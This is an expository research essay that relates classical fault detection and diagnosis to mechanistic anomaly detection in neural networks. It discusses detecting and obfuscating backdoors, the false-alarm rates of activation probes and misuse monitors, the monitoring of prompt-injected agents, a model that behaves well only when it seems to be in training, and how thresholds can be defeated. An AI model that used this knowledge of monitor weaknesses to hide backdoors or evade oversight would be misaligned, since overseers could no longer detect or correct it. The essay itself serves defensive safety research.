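If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach a given leaf at depth $k$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most $1000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%. Suppose a backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{40}$, and its trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and one at depth $b$ in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves. These inputs make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 40, and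 $a$ or $b$ must be at least 20. Because the trigger was chosen at random, $a$ is very unlikely to be that large. Flagging inputs that reach depth 20 or more in the backdoored tree therefore gives at most about 0.1% false alarms and 0.1% missed backdoors.

This is a small but complete example of MAD. The detector examines how the tree reached its answer, evaluates the tree only once, and doesn't need trusted examples or a list of triggers.

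Extending the idea is difficult even for formulas made of ANDs and ORs. Checking each gate separately for unusual input patterns can miss a rare trigger, as a formula found by Thomas Read shows. It computes "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$" except on one input, where the first $n-1$ values are 1 and the last is 0. With 20 values, that is one input in about a million. Yet at every gate, each possible pattern occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger is unusual only in its combination of patterns across gates. A detector that scores a neural network's units one by one could miss a trigger for the same reason.

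### Weights that hide how they work

Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence exists for some functions. The result covers polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that if two programs behave the same way, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

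The attacker starts from a function whose answers look like random bits to anyone without a secret key, and obfuscates it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker removes the part of the key that produces the answer at $x^*$, writes the opposite answer into the program, and obfuscates the result. The defender can read the whole program, but without the missing part of the key, the right and wrong answers at $x^*$ look equally plausible, so no polynomial-time detector does noticeably better than guessing.

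When thermometers drift together, their readings contain no evidence of the fault. Here, the program does contain evidence, because a defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win. But no efficient procedure can extract that evidence.

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce this exact construction. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also point out that a defender with the complete key could easily detect the trigger, and that people who train a network have its whole training history, which may help in a similar way.

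Winer of the Alignment Research Center extended this into an argument for monitoring training. If someone could obfuscate a network's weights adversarially, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights. The program that estimates the network's behaviour would receive each fact the network learned, so a harmful plan could not depend on a fact the program lacked. Winer says extracting all these facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but extracting them during training seems likely to be possible. However, ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. The plan would also do little for someone who had only downloaded the weights.

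### What training leaves readable

Training can also make a network harder to monitor even when no one is attacking it. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how well a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations at a middle layer, detects that a language model is predicting the next token badly. Bad predictions can often be detected from the low probability the model gives its best guess, so Carmichael removed the influence of that confidence, and of the overall size of the activations, before correlating the probe's output with the model's actual error. Across 14 models, removing the influence of confidence eliminated 60% of the original signal on average.

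The remaining signal varied sharply between models. In Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data with similar methods, six designs had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. The two designs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. A third run with the same number of layers and heads, trained on the data with duplicates removed, gave the same result. More flexible, nonlinear probes did not recover the signal.

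In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the correlation fell from 0.31 after 1,000 training steps to 0.11 at the end of training, even though the model's text predictions kept improving. A monitor that worked at an early checkpoint could therefore fail on the finished model. The final correlation was higher, at 0.25, in a model with 1 billion weights and a different design.

Despite the title, architecture does not fully explain the differences in correlation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, attention heads and activations per layer, but their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09, so the training method also matters. The two Pythia designs being compared are the only ones in that family with 24 layers and the only ones with 16 heads, so the comparison cannot show whether layer count or head count matters.

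Carmichael measured ordinary prediction errors, not backdoors or unusual mechanisms. The result may also apply to those, since Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors also did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on a Mistral model of similar size, whose normal and anomalous activations were further apart. Where the signal is still present, its practical use is modest. On question-answering tasks, a probe that flagged 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the errors that confidence monitoring had missed.

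### Premises that fail inside a network

An engineer's residual needs some combination of readings that stays constant whatever a healthy system does. The activations of a trained network may vary at least slightly in every direction on trusted data. If they do, the range of $H$ is the whole space, and no fault direction lies outside it. A monitor can instead use directions in which the activations hardly vary, but it learns these from examples. Without a design specification, it can't rule out a harmless input that moves the activations along them.

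Calculating distinguishability also requires knowing $D$, whose columns give the effect of each fault. An unusual mechanism that nobody has seen has no known column, so we can't calculate in advance how visible it will be or how close a detector comes to the best possible one. Sampath's definition likewise requires a model that includes the fault.

The guarantee for driving software also assumes that only a few modules fail at once, whereas training can routinely produce coordinated errors. Christiano and colleagues' game replaces the limit on the number of faults with a randomly chosen trigger. They acknowledge that this does not fit a model that has learned to behave well only when it seems to be in training, since that model's trigger is not random. Their learning-based defence is also unsatisfying in that case, because a similar learning process produced the problem.

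The decision-tree detector uses full access to a function's workings to guarantee detection, but it can do so only because a leaf's depth indicates how rarely inputs reach it. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. Such circuits are still far simpler than a language model.

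## False alarms

Noise, errors in the system model and harmless novelty all cause false alarms, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose the water tank's residual moves away from zero although the tank isn't leaking. The sensor may have given a noisy reading. The model's constant for the pump may be slightly too high, so the model predicts more water than a healthy pump delivers. Or somebody may have opened a tap to fill a bucket, which is a real but harmless departure from the model.

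### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the noise in a residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault adds 3 to the residual. If the threshold is 2.33, 1% of healthy readings cross it and 25% of faulty readings do not. Raising the threshold to 3.09 cuts false alarms to 0.1% of healthy readings but increases misses to 54% of faulty ones. With one reading a second, even the higher threshold gives about 86 false alarms a day.

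The only way to reduce both kinds of error without a better residual is to use more than one reading. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a fault. If $p$ is the distribution of the residual $r_n$ when the system is healthy and $q$ its distribution when there is a fault, the total is

$$S_n = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{q(r_n)}{p(r_n)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

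and the alarm goes off when $S_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a fault that adds 1 to the residual, the logarithm is simply $r_n - \tfrac12$. It averages $-\tfrac12$ while the system is healthy, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a fault it averages $+\tfrac12$ and the total climbs.

For example, the residuals 0.3, 1.4, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6 and 3.3. No single residual would cross a threshold of 2.33, but the last total sets off a CUSUM alarm if $h$ is 3.

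The table gives approximate averages for this fault. The last column is for a test that checks each reading separately, with its threshold set to give the same low false alarm rate.

| CUSUM threshold $h$ | Readings between false alarms | Readings needed to detect the fault | Readings needed when judging each one separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 25 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 | 110 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 500 |

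Each step down the table makes false alarms more than seven times rarer and adds only four readings to the delay. The delay depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$, which also measures how distinguishable a fault is. Halving a fault's size divides the divergence by four, so detection takes roughly four times as long. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) makes the same point about faint changes in market data.

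Among tests with a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a fault. Gary Lorden proposed this standard because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no test has the shortest delay for every possible starting time of the fault. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal by this standard in the limit of very rare false alarms, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that it is exactly optimal, not only in that limit. The result assumes that the readings are independent and that their distributions before and after the fault are known, so an engineer has to decide which fault to look for.

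### A filter that waits seven seconds

A persistence filter is a cruder way to accumulate evidence. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the one used in their winning entry to a 2025 competition on diagnosing faults in a car engine's air supply. Their detector is a neural network trained to reconstruct sensor readings from fault-free driving. It checks the readings 20 times a second and flags a fault when the reconstruction is poor. The filter raises an alarm only if at least 80% of the checks in the last seven seconds flagged a fault, and the alarm then stays on until the end of the drive.

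If noise gave each judgement a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 112 wrong judgements out of 140 would almost never occur. The system detected faults 87% of the time and gave no false alarms on the data that the organisers supplied, which Coursey and colleagues also used to tune it. Avoiding false alarms delayed detection, however. A 4-millimetre leak set off the alarm only in the last 14% of the drive, and an airflow sensor that read 10% too low went undetected for more than half of a drive.

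The organisers then tested the entry on city driving, which was not in the supplied data. The false-alarm rate averaged 52.6%, and it reached 91.3% on a fault-free drive. The entry still detected every fault, but that means little for an alarm that is on nearly all the time. City driving was new but harmless, and it lasted the whole drive, so waiting seven seconds could not filter it out. The alarm also never switches off once triggered, so one early mistake counts as a false alarm for the rest of the drive.

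Coursey and colleagues suggest training the detector on the new kind of driving, or letting it keep learning throughout its life. But a detector that keeps learning needs a way to tell that the new data are fault-free. Otherwise it may learn to treat a slowly developing fault as normal behaviour.

### Allowing for a wrong model

When the system model is inaccurate, a healthy machine has a nonzero residual even without noise, and averaging more readings doesn't help. In the tank, if the pump's constant is 1.05 but the model uses 1, a healthy tank has a residual of $0.05u$, where $u$ is the pump setting. At a setting of 10 that is 0.5, as large as the leak in the earlier example. A fixed threshold would have to be at least 0.5 to avoid false alarms at that setting, and would then miss a leak of 0.4 even at settings where the error is small. An adaptive threshold of $0.05u$ would be 0.15 at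 a setting of 3 and would catch the leak.

This requires knowing where the model is inaccurate. A residual computed by a neural network poses a particular problem, because the network may give a confident prediction for conditions that it has never encountered. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, several networks learn the same prediction task from fault-free data, starting from different random weights. Each outputs a prediction $\hat\mu_m$ and an estimate of the noise variance $\hat\sigma^2_m$. With $M$ networks and an average prediction $\hat\mu_*$, the total variance is

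$$\hat\sigma_*^2 = \frac1M\sum_m \hat\sigma_m^2 + \frac1M\sum_m(\hat\mu_m-\hat\mu_*)^2.$$

The first term is the noise that the networks predict. The second is their disagreement, which tends to grow in unfamiliar conditions. If the disagreement is above a limit, the system treats the input as out of range and draws no conclusion about faults. Otherwise, it raises an alarm when the residual exceeds $2.58\,\hat\sigma_*$, which should happen for 1% of healthy readings.

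The researchers compared this with a fixed threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms on the training data. They then applied both to new data from three systems.

| System | False alarms, fixed threshold | False alarms, new method | Missed faults, fixed threshold | Missed faults, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14% | 17% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 37% | 51% |
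| Car engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 35% | 38% |

The fixed threshold's false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15% on the truck. The new method reduced false alarms everywhere but missed more faults, partly because it can dismiss a fault as out of range when the fault itself creates unfamiliar conditions. Raising the fixed threshold would also have reduced false alarms and missed more faults. The researchers did not compare the methods at equal false-alarm rates, because matching the rates would have required tuning on the test data. The table therefore cannot show how much of the gain comes from better judgement of uncertainty.

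Disagreement between networks can also miss an anomaly in an input that hardly mattered during training, because the networks may all ignore that input. In the two-unit network, the activation $h_2$ is zero throughout the trusted data, so an anomaly in it could go unnoticed in the same way.

Set-based methods replace probabilities with bounds. The engineer states how far each constant and each noise term can be from its nominal value, computes the set of readings that a healthy machine could produce, and raises an alarm only for a reading outside that set. Suppose both constants of the tank lie between 0.95 and 1.05 and the sensor is exact. With the pump at 3, a healthy tank's reading settles between 2.71 and 3.32. If the constants are really 1, a leak of 0.5 gives a reading of 2.5 and sets off the alarm. A leak of 0.2 goes undetected because its reading of 2.8 is within the healthy range.

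As long as the stated bounds hold, false alarms are impossible. Wider bounds are more likely to hold, but they hide larger faults. For complicated machines, the exact set is often too hard to compute, so engineers enclose it in a simpler shape such as a box. This still prevents false alarms, but faults that fall in the extra space go undetected.

### Residuals that ignore a disturbance

If engineers know what a harmless disturbance does to the readings, they can build a residual that doesn't respond to it at all. They add a term to the linear model,

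$$y = Hx + Ed + Df + v,$$

where $d$ is the unknown size of each disturbance and the columns of $E$ give the directions in which the disturbances push the readings. They then look for a matrix $W$ with both $WH=0$ and $WE=0$. A suitable $W$ other than zero exists if the columns of $H$ and $E$ together do not span the whole space of readings. A fault remains detectable exactly when its column $D_i$ lies outside the range of the combined matrix $(H\;E)$. This is the condition for isolating one fault from another, with the disturbance in the place of the second fault.

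Suppose the three thermometers stand in a row and a heater at one end warms the third by some amount and leaves the first cooler by the same amount. The disturbance's direction is $(-1,0,1)$. The only combination that ignores both the room's temperature and the heater is

$$r = y_1 - 2y_2 + y_3,$$

or a multiple of it. Turning on the heater no longer causes an alarm, but the protection has three costs. If the first thermometer reads 2 degrees too low and the third 2 degrees too high, the errors look just like the heater and disappear from the residual. With one residual left instead of two, it is also impossible to tell which thermometer is faulty. And faults that remain visible stand out less. An error of 3 degrees in the first thermometer had a fault-to-noise ratio of 2.45 in the best residual, and now has half that.

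Each further disturbance leaves one fewer direction in which a residual can detect faults. If sunlight sometimes falls on the third thermometer alone, $H$ and $E$ span all three dimensions, so a residual unaffected by harmless changes would be unaffected by faults too. When exact decoupling is impossible, Chow and colleagues' search for the most robust relations, described earlier, offers a compromise.

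### Rare harm and common alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million cases, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones.

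*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does. The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share in real use. The paper recommends starting from the number of cases that people have time to review, then using harmless traffic to set a threshold that keeps alarms to that number. Some monitors cannot meet a strict limit on false alarms. If a monitor gives 2% of harmless cases the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 2%.

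AUROC hides this difficulty because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could afford to use. To see how much, assume that the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow two normal distributions with the same variance. An AUROC of $A$ then means that their averages are

$$\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 0.85, the average of the best detector on Mistral that used only trusted data, the distance is 1.47. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average, which is 0.86 above the anomalous one. Only about 19% of anomalies score that high. In the million cases above, the detector would catch 19 of the 100 harmful ones, again with 10,000 false alarms. Catching 90% at the same false-alarm rate would take an AUROC of about 0.995.

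Real scores may not follow normal curves, and the result can be worse. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored the activations of an AI agent that had just read a tool's output containing malicious instructions. The monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried them out at least once. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for another. The test was small, with fewer positive cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned.

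Each case in Gao's test consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted against the monitor. If each of ten harmless attempts has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags an agent's calls when they are likely to leak information. It reports that with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one flag, compared with the 69% that independence would imply.

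Verifying a low false-alarm rate also takes many harmless cases. Gao calculates that certifying a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, even if the threshold is set at the highest score among them. The same formula gives about 30,000 cases for a rate of 0.01%.

### Rates from 2026

The figures closest to real use come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, whose score is combined with the probe's. The researchers ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second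 model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

These flag rates include correct flags, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of the traffic. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 to the second stage and the system would flag 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 of the 500 flags would still be false. The second stage helps because its errors differ from the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks and found less agreement between the probe and a language-model classifier than between two such classifiers.

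Google DeepMind has published false-alarm rates for different kinds of harmless traffic, although they come from test sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google uses in Gemini. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with a simpler one that keeps a moving average of its scores.

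| Harmless traffic | False alarms, selected probe | False alarms, simpler probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 75.4% |

Both probes use the highest score from any short stretch of the prompt, so a long prompt gives them more chances to raise a false alarm. The last two rows cover harmless cases that resemble attacks. A monitor's overall false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on who is using the model. The selected probe also missed 8.6% of short attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

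Other companies' monitors have a similar layered design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. Some monitors don't use activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags.

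A threshold that was right when it was set may become wrong after the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while updating the underlying language models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparisons where the rate at least doubled, AUROC changed by no more than 0.006, because the update had shifted harmless and harmful scores together. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where they tested it. But when an attacker replaced 1% of the stored prompts with well-chosen harmful ones, the reset threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

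The Anthropic and Google probes were trained on labelled examples of harm. A detector for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) has only trusted data to learn from, so matching the probes' false-alarm rates would probably be harder.

### Which remedies suit a network

Of the engineering remedies for false alarms, those for noise are the most reliable but probably the least useful for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). A thermometer gives a slightly different reading each time, but a network that receives the same input again computes the same activations, apart from rounding. The spread of scores on trusted data comes from differences between inputs, so repeating an observation doesn't reduce it.

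CUSUM and persistence filters can still combine evidence from different observations, such as an agent's successive actions or the tokens of a reply. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one token with a strange activation cannot trigger it. But all the tokens of a reply depend on the same prompt. If the prompt is unusual in some harmless way, every score may be high, and averaging will then not prevent a false alarm, just as the seven-second filter did not prevent one in city driving.

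A CUSUM test that needs 12 readings is useful against an agent that steals a little data with each of a hundred actions, but not when a single action causes the harm, as in the vault.

Bounds computed from a network's weights would never cause an alarm, for the same reason that the weights cannot serve as the system model. Bounds taken from trusted data do not guarantee against false alarms, because harmless inputs such as $(50,-1)$ can violate them.

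Decoupling seems more promising at first, because a layer with thousands of activations has many directions left to monitor even if some are ignored. In the two-unit network, someone who knew that larger first numbers were harmless could treat changes in $h_1$ as a disturbance and monitor only $h_2$. The input $(-1,3)$ would then raise an alarm and $(50,-1)$ would not, whereas the Mahalanobis distance could rate $(50,-1)$ as the more anomalous of the two. Similarly, based on EleutherAI's plot of Mistral's activations, one might remove the direction that partly separated easy questions from hard ones before looking for Bob.

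But nobody has a list of the harmless disturbances for a language model. New topics, languages, file formats and users' habits can change its activations, as can an honest defence that it never needed in training. Removing a direction could also hide a harmful mechanism that shares it, and nobody can check an unseen mechanism for this overlap because its column of $D$ is unknown.

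## Diagnosis without fault models

Each column of $D$ is a simple fault model, a description of how a component behaves when it fails in a particular way. The earliest diagnostic programs depended on such models. De Kleer and Williams, in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), recall that these programs were powerful if someone had listed every way the parts could fail, and gave wrong diagnoses otherwise. The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) and Reiter's theory need only a model of normal behaviour, so they handle unforeseen faults as easily as familiar ones. The drawback is that they give absurd faults as much weight as common ones.

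### A bulb that glows without current

In their 1989 paper "Physical Negation", Peter Struss and Oskar Dressler illustrated the problem with three bulbs connected in parallel to a battery. One bulb is lit and the other two are dark. Anyone looking at the circuit would conclude that the dark bulbs have burnt out.

Suppose the wires are sound, and call the battery S and the bulbs B1, B2 and B3. Only B3 is lit. The system model has two rules: a working battery supplies a voltage, and a working bulb is lit exactly when it has a voltage. If S and B1 both worked, B1 would be lit, but it is dark, so {S, B1} is a conflict. {S, B2} is a conflict for the same reason. If B3 works, there must be a voltage, and a working B1 or B2 would also be lit, so {B1, B3} and {B2, B3} are conflicts too.

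These four conflicts have two minimal hitting sets, {B1, B2} and {S, B3}. The first is the sensible diagnosis. In the second, the battery is dead and B3 glows without current, which the rules don't forbid because they describe only working bulbs. Each diagnosis involves two faults, so GDE would rank them equally if all four parts were equally likely to fail.

Adding the rule that a bulb without a voltage is dark, whether or not it works, eliminates the absurd diagnosis. Since B3 is lit, there must be a voltage, so B1 and B2 must be broken. S and B3 could still have some other fault. If we also add two fault models, that a broken bulb is always dark and that a faulty battery never supplies a voltage, then the light from B3 proves that both B3 and S are working.

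This has the same effect as exoneration, but it follows from the fault models, so it is only as reliable as those models. For example, a nearly flat battery may still light a bulb, and the rules above would wrongly imply that the battery is not faulty.

Fault models also complicate the algorithms, because the minimal diagnoses no longer determine all the others. In the bulb circuit with fault models, {B1, B2} is a diagnosis but {B1, B2, B3} is not, because a broken B3 could not be lit. Nyberg's *A Generalization of the GDE Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Behavioral Modes* replaces sets of broken components with statements about which modes certain components can be in. With five components and four modes each, a single statement about two of the components can represent 256 diagnoses.

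Knowing how a part fails helps most when the fault looks like normal behaviour. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* gives the example of a rain gauge that reports zero because dust has blocked it. Zero is also the most common correct reading in most places, so a search for unusual readings will not find the blockage. Comparing a gauge with its neighbours works better, but the existing methods performed poorly when a whole cluster of gauges was blocked. Someone who knows that a blocked gauge reads zero can at least be sure that a gauge reporting rain is not completely blocked.

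### Sherlock and the unknown mode

De Kleer and Williams's program Sherlock adds fault models to GDE without assuming that they cover every possible fault. Each component has several modes, such as "good", "output stuck at 1" and "output stuck at 0", and each mode has a probability. Each component also has an "unknown" mode, which has a low probability and makes no predictions, so no reading can contradict it. If a component fails in a way that nobody listed, the readings eliminate its other modes and Sherlock reports that the component is in the unknown mode.

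In the bulb circuit, suppose each part fails in the familiar way (a dead battery or a burnt-out bulb) with probability 0.009 and in an unknown way with probability 0.001. Two burnt-out bulbs then get a weight of $0.009 \times 0.009$. A dead battery together with an unknown fault in B3 gets $0.009 \times 0.001$, which Sherlock halves because the unknown mode does not predict whether B3 is lit. The sensible diagnosis is now 18 times as likely as the absurd one.

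De Kleer and Williams analyze a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, each of which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With an input of 0, the chain should output 1, but it outputs 0. GDE would suspect all three inverters equally. But if A and B usually fail with their output stuck at 1, and C with its output stuck at 0, then A's usual fault cannot have caused the error, because A should output 1 here anyway.

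| Diagnosis, with the other two inverters good | Probability of the mode beforehand | After the first test | After the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| C stuck at 0 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A, B or C in the unknown mode | 0.001 each | 0.03 each | 0.01 each |

After the first test, Sherlock recommends measuring between B and C, which would separate the two leading diagnoses. GDE would not have ranked that point above the one between A and B. The last column shows what happens if the troubleshooter instead sets the input to 1 and reads the correct output, 0. All three known faults predict that reading, while each unknown mode loses half its weight because it makes no prediction.

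A system of $n$ components with $k$ modes each has $k^n$ possible combinations of modes, compared with $2^n$ in GDE. For ten components with four modes each, that is about a million instead of 1,024. To keep this manageable, Sherlock considers only the most probable diagnoses, usually no more than five at a time, and de Kleer and Williams ran it on circuits of up to 400 gates. Struss argued against both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities, and preferred to use fault models only when the reasoning required them.

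### Compatible with the symptom, or enough to produce it

The unknown mode survives every test because it implies nothing. A stricter definition of diagnosis, called abduction, excludes it. In abduction, a diagnosis must imply the symptom, not just avoid contradicting the observations:

$$\text{SD} \cup \Delta \models \text{symptom},$$

where SD is the system description and $\Delta$ now assigns a mode to every component. "B is stuck at 1, and A and C are good" implies that the chain outputs 0. "B is broken in some way" does not. Of the six diagnoses in the table, abduction accepts the three that name a known fault. Without fault models it would accept none, because a bare statement that some part is broken never implies a particular wrong output.

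Abduction therefore explains the symptom, but only if somebody has already described the fault. As a compromise, Sherlock keeps every diagnosis that is consistent with the readings but gives more weight to those that predict them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires the normal mechanism to explain the picture of a safe diamond, not just be compatible with it. This test resembles abduction, although ARC does not use the term. ARC's procedure needs no fault models because it applies the test to the normal mechanism instead of to faults. But when the normal mechanism fails the test, the procedure provides no alternative explanation.

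### Locating faults after training on normal data

An engineer who knows how a system's parts affect one another can often locate a fault without knowing how the parts fail. Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tested this on a simulation of two water tanks, the first draining into the second. Jung assumed that the engineers knew which quantities depend on which, but not the formulas. For example, they would know that a tank's outflow depends on its water level. There were eight such relations, four for the tanks and four for the sensors.

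Jung used standard software to find groups of relations that could be checked against the sensors, then trained small neural networks on fault-free data to supply the missing formulas. This produced seven residuals, each relying on three to five relations. Each network received only the quantities in its own relations, so a fault elsewhere should not affect its residual.

When the first tank leaked, two residuals moved away from zero. They had two relations in common, one for the water level in that tank and one for the sensor on its outflow, so Jung's method correctly narrowed the fault to those two. A third residual should also have moved, which would have left the tank as the only candidate, but its network was probably not accurate enough. Exoneration would have cleared both candidates and left nothing to explain the leak, because each also belonged to a residual that stayed near zero.

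A clogged pipe below the second tank gave a similar result, and the remaining possible fault locations were the true one and one sensor. Jung tested only these two faults and used plots, rather than an automatic alarm, to judge which residuals had moved.

Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, do not even assume that engineers know the relations. Their method learns them, and treats the influence of one sensor's quantity on another's as the component that can fail:

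1. Using normal data, find which sensors' past readings help to predict each sensor. These influences form a graph.
2. Train a neural network that passes information along the graph to predict each sensor's next reading, and set an alarm threshold for each sensor.
3. When a fault occurs, treat the sensors that raise the most alarms as symptoms.
4. Trace the influences back from each symptom, through other symptoms, until reaching sensors that look normal. All the influences on these paths together form a conflict.
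5. Compute the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

Ozgunay and colleagues acknowledge that stopping at sensors that look normal is a form of exoneration. They also assume that the sensors are working.

They tested detection on 20 simulated faults in a chemical plant, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty moments that the detector catches. They averaged the score over normal and faulty moments. A perfect score is 1. Their method averaged 0.70, and the best of three similar methods averaged 0.62. On three subtle faults, their method scored only about 0.15, and none of the others scored above 0.18.

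The evidence on locating faults consists of three case studies. In one, the valve for a reactor's cooling water was sticking. The symptoms were the reactor's temperature and the temperature and flow of its cooling water. The top-ranked diagnosis was the influence of the cooling-water flow on the reactor's temperature, which points to the right valve. But producing this ranking takes more than normal data. Ozgunay and colleagues train the network further on readings taken during the fault and measure how much the weight it gives each influence changes. This requires no labels or earlier examples, but the fault must last long enough to learn from. A single anomalous prediction, like the one in the vault, would be too brief.

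### Planted behaviours as stand-ins

Neural network researchers mostly use planted behaviours where an engineer would use fault models. Examples include backdoors and Bob's faulty rule in EleutherAI's experiments.

But a planted behaviour is a single example of a fault, whereas the rule that a bulb cannot light without a voltage covers every bulb, working or broken. That is why the rule could eliminate a diagnosis. Nobody knows a comparable law for the harmful mechanisms that training might produce, so planted examples cannot rule anything out. A detector that misses them is clearly inadequate, but catching them shows only that it can find faults people thought of. If researchers also train the detector on planted behaviours, it will have the weakness of the earliest diagnostic programs, which depended on a complete list of faults.

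Christiano's naturally occurring pairs of mechanisms include the two ways a model can get a fact wrong in a story, from ignorance or in character. With such pairs, a detector cannot succeed by picking up the traces that narrow finetuning leaves, but it is hard to know which mechanism was at work in each case. A researcher could ask the model the same question outside the story. A correct answer would suggest that the character's mistake was deliberate, but this is weaker evidence than having planted the trigger oneself. Neither mechanism in such a pair is harmful, so separating them shows that a detector can tell mechanisms apart, as mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) requires, but not that it can tell which ones matter.

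The probes that Anthropic and Google train on labelled requests for weapons or cyberattacks are closer to Sherlock's known fault modes. A MAD detector running beside them could serve as the unknown mode. However, Sherlock requires a prior probability for the unknown mode. A manufacturer might estimate that from repair records, but no such records exist for mechanisms that nobody has identified.

### Failures in teams of agents

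An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Developers often combine several agents, with one planning, another searching and a third checking the result. The agents and the steps in their log are ready-made components for diagnosis, and people can read the messages the agents exchange. Locating a fault should therefore be much easier than it is inside a single network.

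Researchers have also compiled lists of how these teams fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, the best-known list for multi-agent systems, which has 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 runs. They include withholding information from another agent and failing to verify the result. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) derived nine failure categories, including inventing information and misreading a tool's output, from failed runs on three kinds of task. They then froze the list and applied it to 45 failures from other systems to check whether it was complete. Marking up all 170 runs took more than 62 hours.

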